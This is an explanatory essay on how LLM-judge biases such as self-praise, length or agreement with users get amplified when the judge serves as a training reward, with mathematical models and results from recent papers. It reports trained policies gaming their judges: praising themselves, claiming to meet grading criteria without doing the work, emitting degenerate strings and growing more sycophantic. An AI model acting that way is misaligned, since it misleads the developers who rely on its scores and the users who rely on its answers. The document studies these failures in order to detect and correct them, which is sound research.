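# Why judge biases that are tolerable in evaluation become exploitable in training

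## What a judge does in evaluation and in training

A judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers of language models use judges where no rule can check an answer (medical advice, creative writing, open scientific questions) and human graders would be too slow or too expensive. They often use the same judge to grade finished answers, so that they can tell which of two models is better, and to provide the reward when they train a model. A judge that is good enough for evaluation can still do damage in training.

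Suppose a judge scores answers accurately on a scale from 0 to 1, except that it adds half a point to any answer that praises itself. If 1% of a model's answers do so, the judge overstates the model's average score by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 points, which is too little to matter in a comparison. Even a rival that praised itself three times as often would gain an unfair lead of only 0.01 points. But if the same judge supplies the reward in training, each self-praising answer earns half a point more than an equally good plain one. Training therefore makes self-praise more frequent, and the model can end up praising itself in every answer. The judge's average error would then be 0.5 points, even though its flaw hasn't changed.

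Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran nearly this experiment. They added a 0.5 bonus for self-praise to a judge's score and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on the sum. Self-praise began rising sharply around training step 460 on a health dataset and step 478 on an instruction-following one, while the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

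A judge can have an exploitable bias without anyone planting it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with an ordinary judge. By step 600 of one run, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for talking about their own correctness, length or compliance with the grading criteria. In the printed excerpt, one answer describes a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution instead of carrying it out, and states that it meets the criteria. It scored 1.000, while another of their models wrote out the equations and scored 0.648. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims and had it regrade the flagged answers, the first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

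### Kinds of judge

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a reward model as a language model modified to output a single score instead of text. A reward model usually learns from human choices between pairs of answers, and its score predicts which answer a person would prefer.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no extra training to grade. It receives instructions, the material to grade and perhaps a few graded examples, then writes a verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts these judges by whether they score one answer at a time, state a preference between two, or rank more than two. Developers commonly check such a judge by measuring how well its verdicts agree with human ratings.

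The third kind works through a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether each criterion applies to the answer, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria that apply, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming the warning signs, and −4 for recommending a drug without cautions. An answer that advises emergency care, leaves out the warning signs and recommends the drug without cautions gets (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. Splitting the grade into small questions makes it easier to audit, but a language model still answers each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relays an earlier observation by He and colleagues that models trained on rubrics fooled the verifier with verbose self-evaluations.

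A bias feature is any property of an answer that raises the judge's score without raising the answer's quality. Self-praise is one example. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* collects others from earlier work, including length, fake references, rich formatting and, in comparisons, appearing in the position the judge favours. The base rate of a bias feature is how often it occurs in the model's answers before training.

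### What developers do with the scores

Developers compare models by giving them the same prompts and averaging the judge's scores for each model's answers. They can also use the judge for best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. The judge can also label training data by marking the better answer in each of many pairs. Developers then train on these pairs, either to build a reward model or to adjust the language model directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced 100,000 labelled pairs this way, using one large reward model in place of human labellers.

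The fourth use is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If self-praise goes from 1% of answers to all of them and nothing else changes, each self-praising answer becomes a hundred times as probable, and the divergence is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, although it changes no weights. Wahi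 (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an upper bound on its divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, about 1.8 nats for sixteen samples. Both a larger n and a longer training run increase the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure selects for a high judge score. KL divergence is an imperfect measure of that pressure because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats.

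Many of the experiments on judges as rewards use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy answers one prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly an answer is reinforced or suppressed. If eight answers are equally good, but seven score 0.6 and one scores 1.1 because it praises itself, the self-praising answer gets an advantage of about +2.5 and the others get about −0.35 each. A bonus of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would produce the same advantages, because the spread shrinks along with the bonus. In real groups the answers also differ in quality, which widens the spread and reduces the effect of a small bonus. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group, and *From Judgment Quality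 to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of such groups as one test of a judge's usefulness in training.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

judge score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is what the developer wants, and nobody observes it directly. Noise is the part of a judge's verdict that changes at random, for instance when the judge grades the same answer twice and gives different verdicts. Bias is the part that recurs whenever an answer has a particular feature.

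Noise averages out over many prompts. If it has a standard deviation of 0.2 points per answer, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.006, so the self-praise error of 0.005 is too small to detect. With a million prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.0002. The self-praise error would still be 0.005, which would now be easy to detect but still wouldn't matter for choosing between models.

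Grading every answer several times also removes noise but not bias. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates phone apps. When its judge graded each attempt five times and split its single verdict into separate checks, the success rate rose from 72.52 to 77.42. Reducing noise is useful, but if a judge awards the same undeserved half point all five times, repeated grading won't remove it. The screening method in *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for national use, has the same limit. It compares the spread of scores between answers with the judge's random variation on a single answer, so it would count a stable bonus for self-praise as signal. The report warns that the screen does not establish calibration.

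Some bias is harmless even in training. If a judge gives every answer 0.3 points too many, it still ranks the answers correctly, and Wahi uses this case to show that best-of-n with this judge cannot systematically lower quality. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean. Bias is dangerous when it differs between answers to the same prompt.

### Fixed answers and changing answers

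In static evaluation, the answers are already written, so the judge's scores can't change them. If the judge favors some feature, the damage is the size of the bonus it gives that feature times the fraction of answers that have it, and a rare feature stays rare. In training, the scores determine which answers the policy produces next. The bonus therefore makes the feature more common, and even a modest bonus compounds because it is applied at every step.

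A judge's high accuracy on ordinary answers gives little protection against exploitation in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that six judges of mathematical answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own work. In 12 of the paper's 36 main GRPO runs, the policy still learned to collect reward with degenerate strings, such as a lone opening brace. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from a range of earlier studies that developers have to check a reward on the answers the policy produces during optimization.

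Exploitation is not inevitable, because a judge can only reward what the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues planted the degenerate strings in the policy's fine-tuning data, and they saw no exploitation within 300 steps in control runs without planting. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset that Wang, Hao and colleagues tried, the policy never took up the rewarded feature, probably because the feature occurred too rarely.

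The training judge is the judge whose scores are used as the reward, and its score is also called the proxy score. Because this score rises whether the policy improves or exploits the judge, researchers also use a reference judge, a stronger or separate judge reserved for measurement. It lets them identify the onset of exploitation, the step at which exploitation becomes measurable, and over-optimization, the phase in which the proxy score rises while quality falls. Gao and colleagues published the best-known curves of over-optimization, using what they called a gold reward model as the reference judge.

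Even a gold judge has biases. The model that Wang, Hao and colleagues had taught self-praise on instruction-following data scored higher than the cleanly trained one on Arena-Hard (10.5 to 8.5), a benchmark that a language model grades by comparing pairs of answers. But it scored lower on IFBench (23.7 to 33.3), a test of instruction following. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator rewards some of the same patterns.

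### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expanded a 2017 post in which Garrabrant had split the law into four mechanisms. In the regressional form, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error, so part of the winning score among sixteen answers comes from noise in the judge. In the extremal form, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a judge that learned from short answers that longer is better still rewards length at five thousand words. In the causal form, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so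 a judge may reward length, and padding then raises the score without adding information. The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals, such as a policy that learns how its judge grades and writes text to manipulate the grade.

These forms differ in how much harm they can do. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form unavoidable, but it is mild on its own. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings a fixed fraction of a point in quality, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the variance of quality is three times that of noise, the fraction is three quarters. Quality then rises less than the score does, but it still rises. For quality to fall, there must be another cause, such as errors with heavy tails, where very large errors are not rare enough. In that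 case, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), score and quality can even become negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs.

The extremal form may be at work instead, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because it doesn't appear in typical outputs, which are what a static evaluation contains. The self-praise bonus is closest to the causal form, because the judge already gives it to ordinary answers, and adding more praise raises the score without improving quality. The policy doesn't have to understand its judge for any of this to happen. As Wahi notes, it is enough that the procedure keeps whatever scores high. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for the adversarial form, and they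 warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### The decisions, in order

Someone who wants to train against a judge has to settle roughly the following:

1. What the judge over-rewards, and how often the policy already produces it. This is cheapest to find out before training starts.
2. Which judge to use. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is the obvious criterion, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for going by the quality of the policy that comes out of training.
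3. Whether to label a set of answer pairs once and train on those, or to have the judge score fresh answers throughout the run.
4. What to monitor besides the proxy score.
5. How far to push before stopping.
6. Which checkpoint (a saved state of the model) to keep, and whether the training judge should have any part in choosing it.
7. How to measure the finished model, and with which reference judge, given that a second judge may share the biases of the first.

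## How selection enlarges a small judge bias

Training against a judge spreads any property that tends to come with a high score, even if it has nothing to do with quality. The property spreads faster when answers that have it outscore the others by more, and when the policy's answers vary more in whether they have it. Selection can't spread a property that no answer has or that every answer already has. The covariance between the property and the score, the usual measure of how much two quantities vary together, reflects both the score difference and the variation among answers.

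### The covariance identity

A simple model of training makes the relation exact. Take one prompt, and write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and J(y) for the judge's score. Suppose that training turns the starting policy into

pₛ(y) = p₀(y) × exp(s × J(y)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number s stands for the optimization pressure. At s = 0 nothing has changed. At s = 10, an answer that scores 0.1 points more than another has become e times (about 2.7 times) more probable relative to it. The formula is not arbitrary. Developers often maximize the average judge score minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy, and if the penalty is 1/s points per nat, this is the best possible policy. Real training algorithms only approximate it.

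Now let g(y) be any number that describes an answer, such as its length, or 1 if it praises itself and 0 if not. Write Eₛ for an average over the answers of the policy at pressure s. When s increases slightly, each answer's weight changes in proportion to its score, and Z(s) changes in proportion to the average score. Differentiating the average of g therefore gives

d/ds Eₛ[g] = Eₛ[g × J] − Eₛ[g] × Eₛ[J] = Covₛ(g, J)

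The average of any feature changes with the selection pressure s at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the judge's score. This covariance is taken under the policy at pressure s, so it changes as s changes.

If an answer either has the feature or lacks it, the covariance is p(1 − p) × d, where p is the share of answers with the feature and d is the average score of answers with it minus the average score of those without. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when 1% of answers have the feature and 0.25 when half do. If g is the judge's score, the covariance is the variance of that score, which is never negative. So in this model, selection raises the average judge score for any judge, until all the answers score the same.

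*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same model to language models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model learned from human preferences.) The paper proves that when pressure rises from 0 to s, the change in a feature equals its covariance with exp(s × J) under the starting policy, divided by Z(s). At low pressure, this is close to s times the feature's covariance with the score. A developer can estimate that covariance from answers the starting policy has already written.

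The average score gap can mislead at high pressure, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0.6, while 99% of answers that agree with the user score 0.5 and the other 1% score 1.0. Agreeing answers average only 0.505, so mild pressure makes them rarer. Once s passes about 10.4, however, they are more common than they were before training, because the few that score 1.0 get so much weight.

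Shapira and colleagues tested how often judges favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n sampling with an instruction-tuned model. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. The score gaps predicted the direction of these changes even though the researchers had measured them on a different model's answers.

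Best-of-n follows a slightly different rule, which Shapira and colleagues also derive. If a fraction u of the starting policy's answers score no higher than a given answer, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹ (ignoring ties). With n = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as probable and the median answer about 2,000 times less probable. Best-of-n can select only from its n candidates, so no answer can become more than n times as probable, whereas exponential reweighting has no such limit. If 1% of answers contain self-praise, only 15% of groups of sixteen include such an answer, so at most 15% of selected answers can contain it.

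### A cheap feature

In the self-praise example, the base rate is 1% and the bonus is 0.5. If self-praise is otherwise unrelated to quality, the pressure acts on the two separately, because exp(s × (quality + bonus)) = exp(s × quality) × exp(s × bonus). The pressure therefore multiplies the odds of self-praise by exp(0.5s), regardless of how much the answers differ in quality.

The odds start at 1 to 99. At s = 10 the multiplier is about 148, which brings them to 1.5 to 1.

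| Pressure s | Share of answers with self-praise | Average inflation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 14 | 92% | 0.46 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.50 |

The damage a judge's bias does in static evaluation is the feature's base rate times the bonus, but this product is a poor guide to the danger in training. A judge that adds 0.05 points for a feature found in 10% of answers inflates the average by 0.005, as does a judge that adds 0.005 to every answer. Under selection pressure, the first judge's inflation can grow to at most 0.05 as the feature spreads, while the second judge's stays at 0.005 because every answer already gets the bonus. The first judge's feature reaches half the answers at a pressure of about 44. The size of the bonus determines both the maximum inflation and how quickly the feature spreads as pressure increases.

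The selection pressure needed to spread a feature grows slowly as the feature gets rarer. With a bonus of 0.5, a feature with a base rate of 1% reaches half the answers at s = 9.2. If only one answer in a million has the feature, it reaches half at s = 27.6, so making it ten thousand times rarer only triples the pressure required. However, the formula assumes that training covers every possible answer. A real run uses only the answers it samples, and a one-in-a-million feature may never appear among them. How fast a feature spreads per training step also depends on the algorithm, and GRPO changes the speed considerably by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

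### When a bias stays small

Other biases contribute the same share of the gain in score however many candidates the judge chooses from. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across answers, the judge's bias has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The variance of the score, which is their sum, is then 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. By the result of Gao and colleagues for independent normal quantities, the bias's share of any gain in score from best-of-n equals its share of the variance, which is 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%. With sixteen candidates, the winner scores on average 1.84 points above a typical answer, and 1.69 of these points are quality. With a thousand candidates, the figures are 3.38 and 3.10. The bias's contribution grows from 0.15 to 0.28 points, but its share stays at about 8%.

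When the candidates hardly differ in quality, most of the gain in score comes from the bias instead. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for quality and the same judge, the bias supplies 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 90%, of the gain. The best-scoring of sixteen answers now scores 0.56 points above a typical answer, and only 0.06 of those points come from quality. A policy can reach this point by improving, because once nearly all of its answers to a prompt are about as good as it can make them, the remaining differences in score come mostly from what the judge over-rewards. The same happens with prompts so easy or so hard that all the answers are equally good or equally bad.

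Some evidence suggests that normal distributions are a reasonable first approximation. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They found that optimizing against the smaller models resembled choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information about which is larger. They also show that if rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a policy that diverges K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K) in reward.

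This bound lets us compare the score gain from a feature with the gain from improving quality by the same KL divergence. Raising self-praise from 1% to 92% of answers takes about 3.9 nats of KL divergence and raises the score by 0.45. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, using the same 3.9 nats to improve quality raises the score by at most 0.28, so self-praise gives the larger gain. If the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 2.8, and quality can give a much larger gain than self-praise.

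Unlike a normally distributed bias, a rare feature has a variance that grows as it spreads. In the exponential model, the score rises at a rate equal to its variance, and each independent part of the score contributes its own variance to that rate. A 0.5 bonus for self-praise has a variance of 0.25 × p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that contain self-praise. At a base rate of 1%, this is 0.0025, so if quality has a variance of 0.01, self-praise at first accounts for 20% of the rise in score. When half the answers contain self-praise, the bonus has a variance of 0.0625 and accounts for 86% of the rise. A developer who measures the bias's share of the variance before training, when the feature is rare, will therefore underestimate how large that share can become. If quality has a variance of 1 instead, the share peaks at 6%.

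### Errors with heavy tails

So far, a small bias could dominate only where quality varied little or where the feature was easy to add. The judge's error can also dominate when quality varies a good deal and the error is usually small, if it is occasionally enormous.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal distributions and power laws are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the judge's score as true quality plus an error. They find that whether keeping the KL divergence small protects quality depends on the tail of the error.

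Their basic theorem assumes only that the score distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean. For any target score, however high, and any divergence, however small, there is another distribution within that divergence of the original whose average score is above the target. The proof constructs this distribution by picking a threshold t, raising the probability of scores above t to c/t for a fixed c, and scaling the rest down. The average rises by about c or more, because scores above t now occur with probability c/t. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

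Suppose scores under the reference policy exceed x with probability 1/x³. A trained policy can add at least 10 points to its average by scoring above 1,000 in one answer out of a hundred, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Scoring above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but requires only about 0.0003 nats. If scores exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ instead, either method would require about 10 nats.

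A second theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits its average, and as the divergence shrinks to zero, the average returns to its value under the starting policy. A third extends the heavy-tail result to language models. Because a language model adds one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text, some policy can produce any given reweighting of finished answers. Together, the theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If quality is light-tailed and the error makes the score heavy-tailed, there are policies with a divergence near zero and an arbitrarily high score whose average quality is no better than the starting policy's. These results do not require the error to be independent of quality.

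The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with an ordinary KL penalty, score and divergence would both keep growing, so quality could also improve. They are more worried about training with a cap on the divergence, where the policy can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

The reassuring results require independence. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under the best policy grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for a cruder kind of selection, which keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. If error is independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and quality's tail is lighter by a wide enough margin, raising the threshold brings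 the average quality of the surviving answers back to that of an unselected answer. This happens because the score is the sum of quality and error, and a huge score is far more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderately large error plus unusually high quality. If error is very light-tailed, a huge error is so improbable that a huge score is more likely to come from high quality, and average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises.

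A simulation in the same paper shows that such a judge can look ordinary before selection. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, so the error made up a fifth of the variance in the judge's scores. With normally distributed error, best-of-n kept improving quality up to n = 65,536. With lognormal or Student-t error, quality rose at first and then declined, and in five of six cases the decline began at around n = 100 to 1,000. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never improved quality appreciably.

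Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have moved a policy more than 13 nats from Llama. The policy would have gained less than 0.03 points. They conclude that these reward models look light-tailed, but concede that they searched only a tiny part of the space. A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence about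 the error, which nobody can observe separately.

In a later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, by giving the reward model raw token sequences without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail, and a second reward model's score of the decoded text rose and then fell. The setup is artificial, since a deployed judge normally sees the prompt, but it shows that the tail depends on both the judge and the policy. A policy trained to find high scores can produce a heavy tail that ordinary samples don't have.

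In another experiment, the same researchers raised the reward to powers as high as the tenth while keeping its sign. This stretches the extremes without changing the order of any two answers, so the judge's accuracy at ranking pairs did not change. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the stretched reward with GRPO and a KL penalty first improved and then collapsed, according to a stronger reward model.

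Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse. KL averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. A Rényi divergence of order α > 1 averages a power of that ratio instead, so making a rare answer thousands of times more probable adds a large penalty even if the answer remains rare. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a large family of heavy-tailed rewards, capping this divergence also caps the average score. They prove a similar limit for best-of-n.

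Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A rubric judge that scores between 0 and 1 is already bounded, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed. For such judges, the heavy-tail theorems matter less than the gains from easily produced features, which don't require extreme scores. Clipping an unbounded reward can do harm when large differences in reward reflect large differences in what the developer wants, as with a trading agent's profits. Clipping removes those differences from the training signal.

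### When error and quality depend on each other

Independence has done a lot of work in these calculations, and real judges probably violate it. The covariance identity shows what is at stake. Let g be quality itself, and let the judge's score be quality plus bias. Then

d/ds Eₛ[quality] = Varₛ(quality) + Covₛ(quality, bias)

If quality and bias are independent, the last term is zero, and more pressure can never lower average quality in this model. Average quality falls only when the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of quality. This means the answers the judge overrates must be worse than the others by enough to outweigh the benefit of selecting for quality. Once a policy's answers are uniformly good, their quality varies little, so more pressure can lower average quality even if the covariance is only weakly negative.

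Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models appeared light-tailed. If error were also independent of quality, optimization should not have lowered quality, yet Gao and colleagues had observed that it did. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because a policy that seeks out high error also activates features that people dislike. They allow for other explanations, such as heavier tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

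Stricter selection can stop improving quality even when a judge's errors average to zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on mediocre answers, those with quality between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky errors, because these outnumber the excellent answers. However strict the selection, average quality never rises above 1, the top of the mediocre range. If the same errors were independent of quality, average quality would keep rising without limit as selection became stricter.

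*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. It builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which distinguishes a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. The later paper finds that when the error depends on the goal, even a light-tailed error can produce the strong form, and in that paper's setting a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. A light tail is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. The paper also describes a benign form, in which the correlation between measure and goal vanishes among the highest scores while the goal keeps improving, so a judge that can no longer tell the best answers apart may still have selected good ones.

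### Inflated scores and real harm

An inflated score misleads the developer but does not necessarily make the answers worse. In the self-praise calculation, the feature was unrelated to quality, and the policy at s = 14 had exactly the quality that an unbiased judge would have produced at the same pressure, though its score was 0.46 points too high. Users are worse off only if the feature reduces quality or is selected in place of it.

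Some features make an answer worse, as when self-praise replaces a derivation. Suppose self-praise lowers an answer's quality by 0.2 points, and the judge's score reflects that loss but still includes the 0.5 bonus. Self-praise then has a net advantage of 0.3 points, so it still spreads, though more slowly than before. If the loss exceeded the bonus, training would suppress self-praise. Let the rest of quality vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.1. Average quality then changes at a rate of 0.01 − 0.06 × p(1 − p), which is positive while self-praise is rare. At s = 11, average quality has risen by 0.07 points and the average judge score by 0.17. Between s = 11 and s = 20, self-praise spreads through most of the answers, the gain in score grows to 0.44, and the gain in quality shrinks to 0.04. This is over-optimization, and it occurs with a light-tailed error and a constant bonus.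 Quality later recovers in this calculation, once nearly every answer contains self-praise and selection again acts mainly on the rest of quality, but only because the rest can improve without limit.

Displacement can occur even when the bias feature does not make answers worse. It occurs whenever selection pressure is limited, either by the number of candidates in best-of-n or by a cap on the divergence. In the normal example, where the feature does not lower quality, an unbiased judge choosing among sixteen answers with a quality spread of 1 gains 1.77 points of quality. The biased judge gains 1.69, a loss of 4%. With a quality spread of 0.1, the unbiased judge gains 0.18 points and the biased one gains 0.06, so two thirds of the possible improvement is lost because the biased judge selects mostly for the bias feature.

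In the planted-bias experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues, some biases slowed improvement and others reversed it. The bonus for self-praise left the model worse on HealthBench than before training. With a bonus for particular words (44.4) or for phrases of blessing (43.2), the model still improved on its starting score of 42.8, but by less than it did with clean training. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, bonuses for particular words and for a fixed format both lowered the score to 27.3, from 31.7 for the untrained model. Every bonus was 0.5, so bonus size can't explain why the outcomes differed. The explanation must lie in how the rewarded feature affects the answer and everything else the policy might have learned.

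If a developer knows which feature the judge favours and can detect it, the same mathematics gives the smallest effective correction, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that has the feature. Shapira and colleagues show that, of all the policies that don't increase the unwanted feature, this correction produces the one closest to the ordinary trained policy. For the easy-to-add feature, the penalty is 0.5, the same size as the judge's bonus. They did not test the correction in training, and they warn that the detector can be exploited too. If it misses indirect forms of agreement or praise, those forms keep their bonus and training can still push the policy towards them.

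## What a correct ranking of models says about a judge as a reward

Developers often check a judge by seeing whether it ranks models in the same order as human graders. A judge that passes this test can still misorder two answers to the same prompt, and training depends on such comparisons. A judge that orders a policy's current answers correctly can still be wrong about answers the policy doesn't write yet. Even a judge that orders every possible answer correctly can score the worse of two policies higher.

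### From models to single answers

Suppose three models' answers average 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0 in quality on a ten-point scale. A judge scores quality accurately but adds 0.5 points when an answer has a feature it is biased towards, which appears in 10%, 12% and 11% of the models' answers, respectively. The judge's average scores are 6.05, 6.56 and 7.055, so it ranks the models correctly and keeps the gaps between them almost the same. The order couldn't have reversed however often the feature appeared in each model's answers, because the bias raises a model's average by at most 0.5 points and neighbouring models differ in quality by 0.5 points.

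A judge that ranks models correctly can still misrank single answers. An answer of quality 6.8 with the feature scores 7.3, while an answer of quality 7.0 without it scores 7.0. If a policy writes both in reply to one prompt, training reinforces the worse one more strongly. Training can also make the ranking of models wrong. If the best model learns to put the feature in every answer while its average quality falls to 6.7, its average score rises from 7.055 to 7.2.

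Random errors affect a judge's comparisons of single answers far more than its rankings of models. Suppose the judge's score for each answer is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one answer has a quality of 7.0 and another 6.5, the judge prefers the better one only 57% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, the errors largely cancel, so the judge will almost certainly rank two models correctly if their average quality differs by the same 0.5 points. A judge can therefore produce a reliable leaderboard while doing little better than chance on the single comparisons used in training.

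### Agreement within a prompt

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how well a judge's overall agreement with reference scores carries over to choosing among answers to the same prompt. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg warns that they are only proxies for quality.

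Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), because some prompts get poor answers from every model and the judge's scores reflect this. Agreement about which prompts get poor answers doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, and GRPO discards it by subtracting the group's mean.

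When the judge chose one answer out of four, it achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. If scores and quality were normally distributed and never tied, the share of the improvement it achieved would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%. Ties explain at least part of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied, and two or more answers shared the top score for 99% of prompts in a sample of 500.

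The choice of test answers can hide these problems. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the same judge's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its captured share to 67.2%. The easy comparisons raised both figures, but the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A policy's answers to one prompt are usually similar, so a test that includes obviously bad answers overstates the judge's value in training.

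Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve the problem. Across five judges, an order-preserving recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured share almost unchanged, since it can't change which answer comes first. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked better on 7,000 pairs, cutting ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raising the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when judges compared all six pairs among four answers, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately. In a pilot of only 40 prompts, GPT-5's captured share was 68.6% with pairwise comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores.

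Landesberg trained no models, and the main experiment mixed answers from several models, whereas the answers in a training group come from one policy. A pilot with four samples from a single model found an overall correlation of 0.70 and a captured share of 2.2%, but it covered only 24 prompts. A low within-prompt correlation also doesn't distinguish random errors and ties, which slow learning, from a consistent bonus for some feature, which steers learning in the wrong direction.

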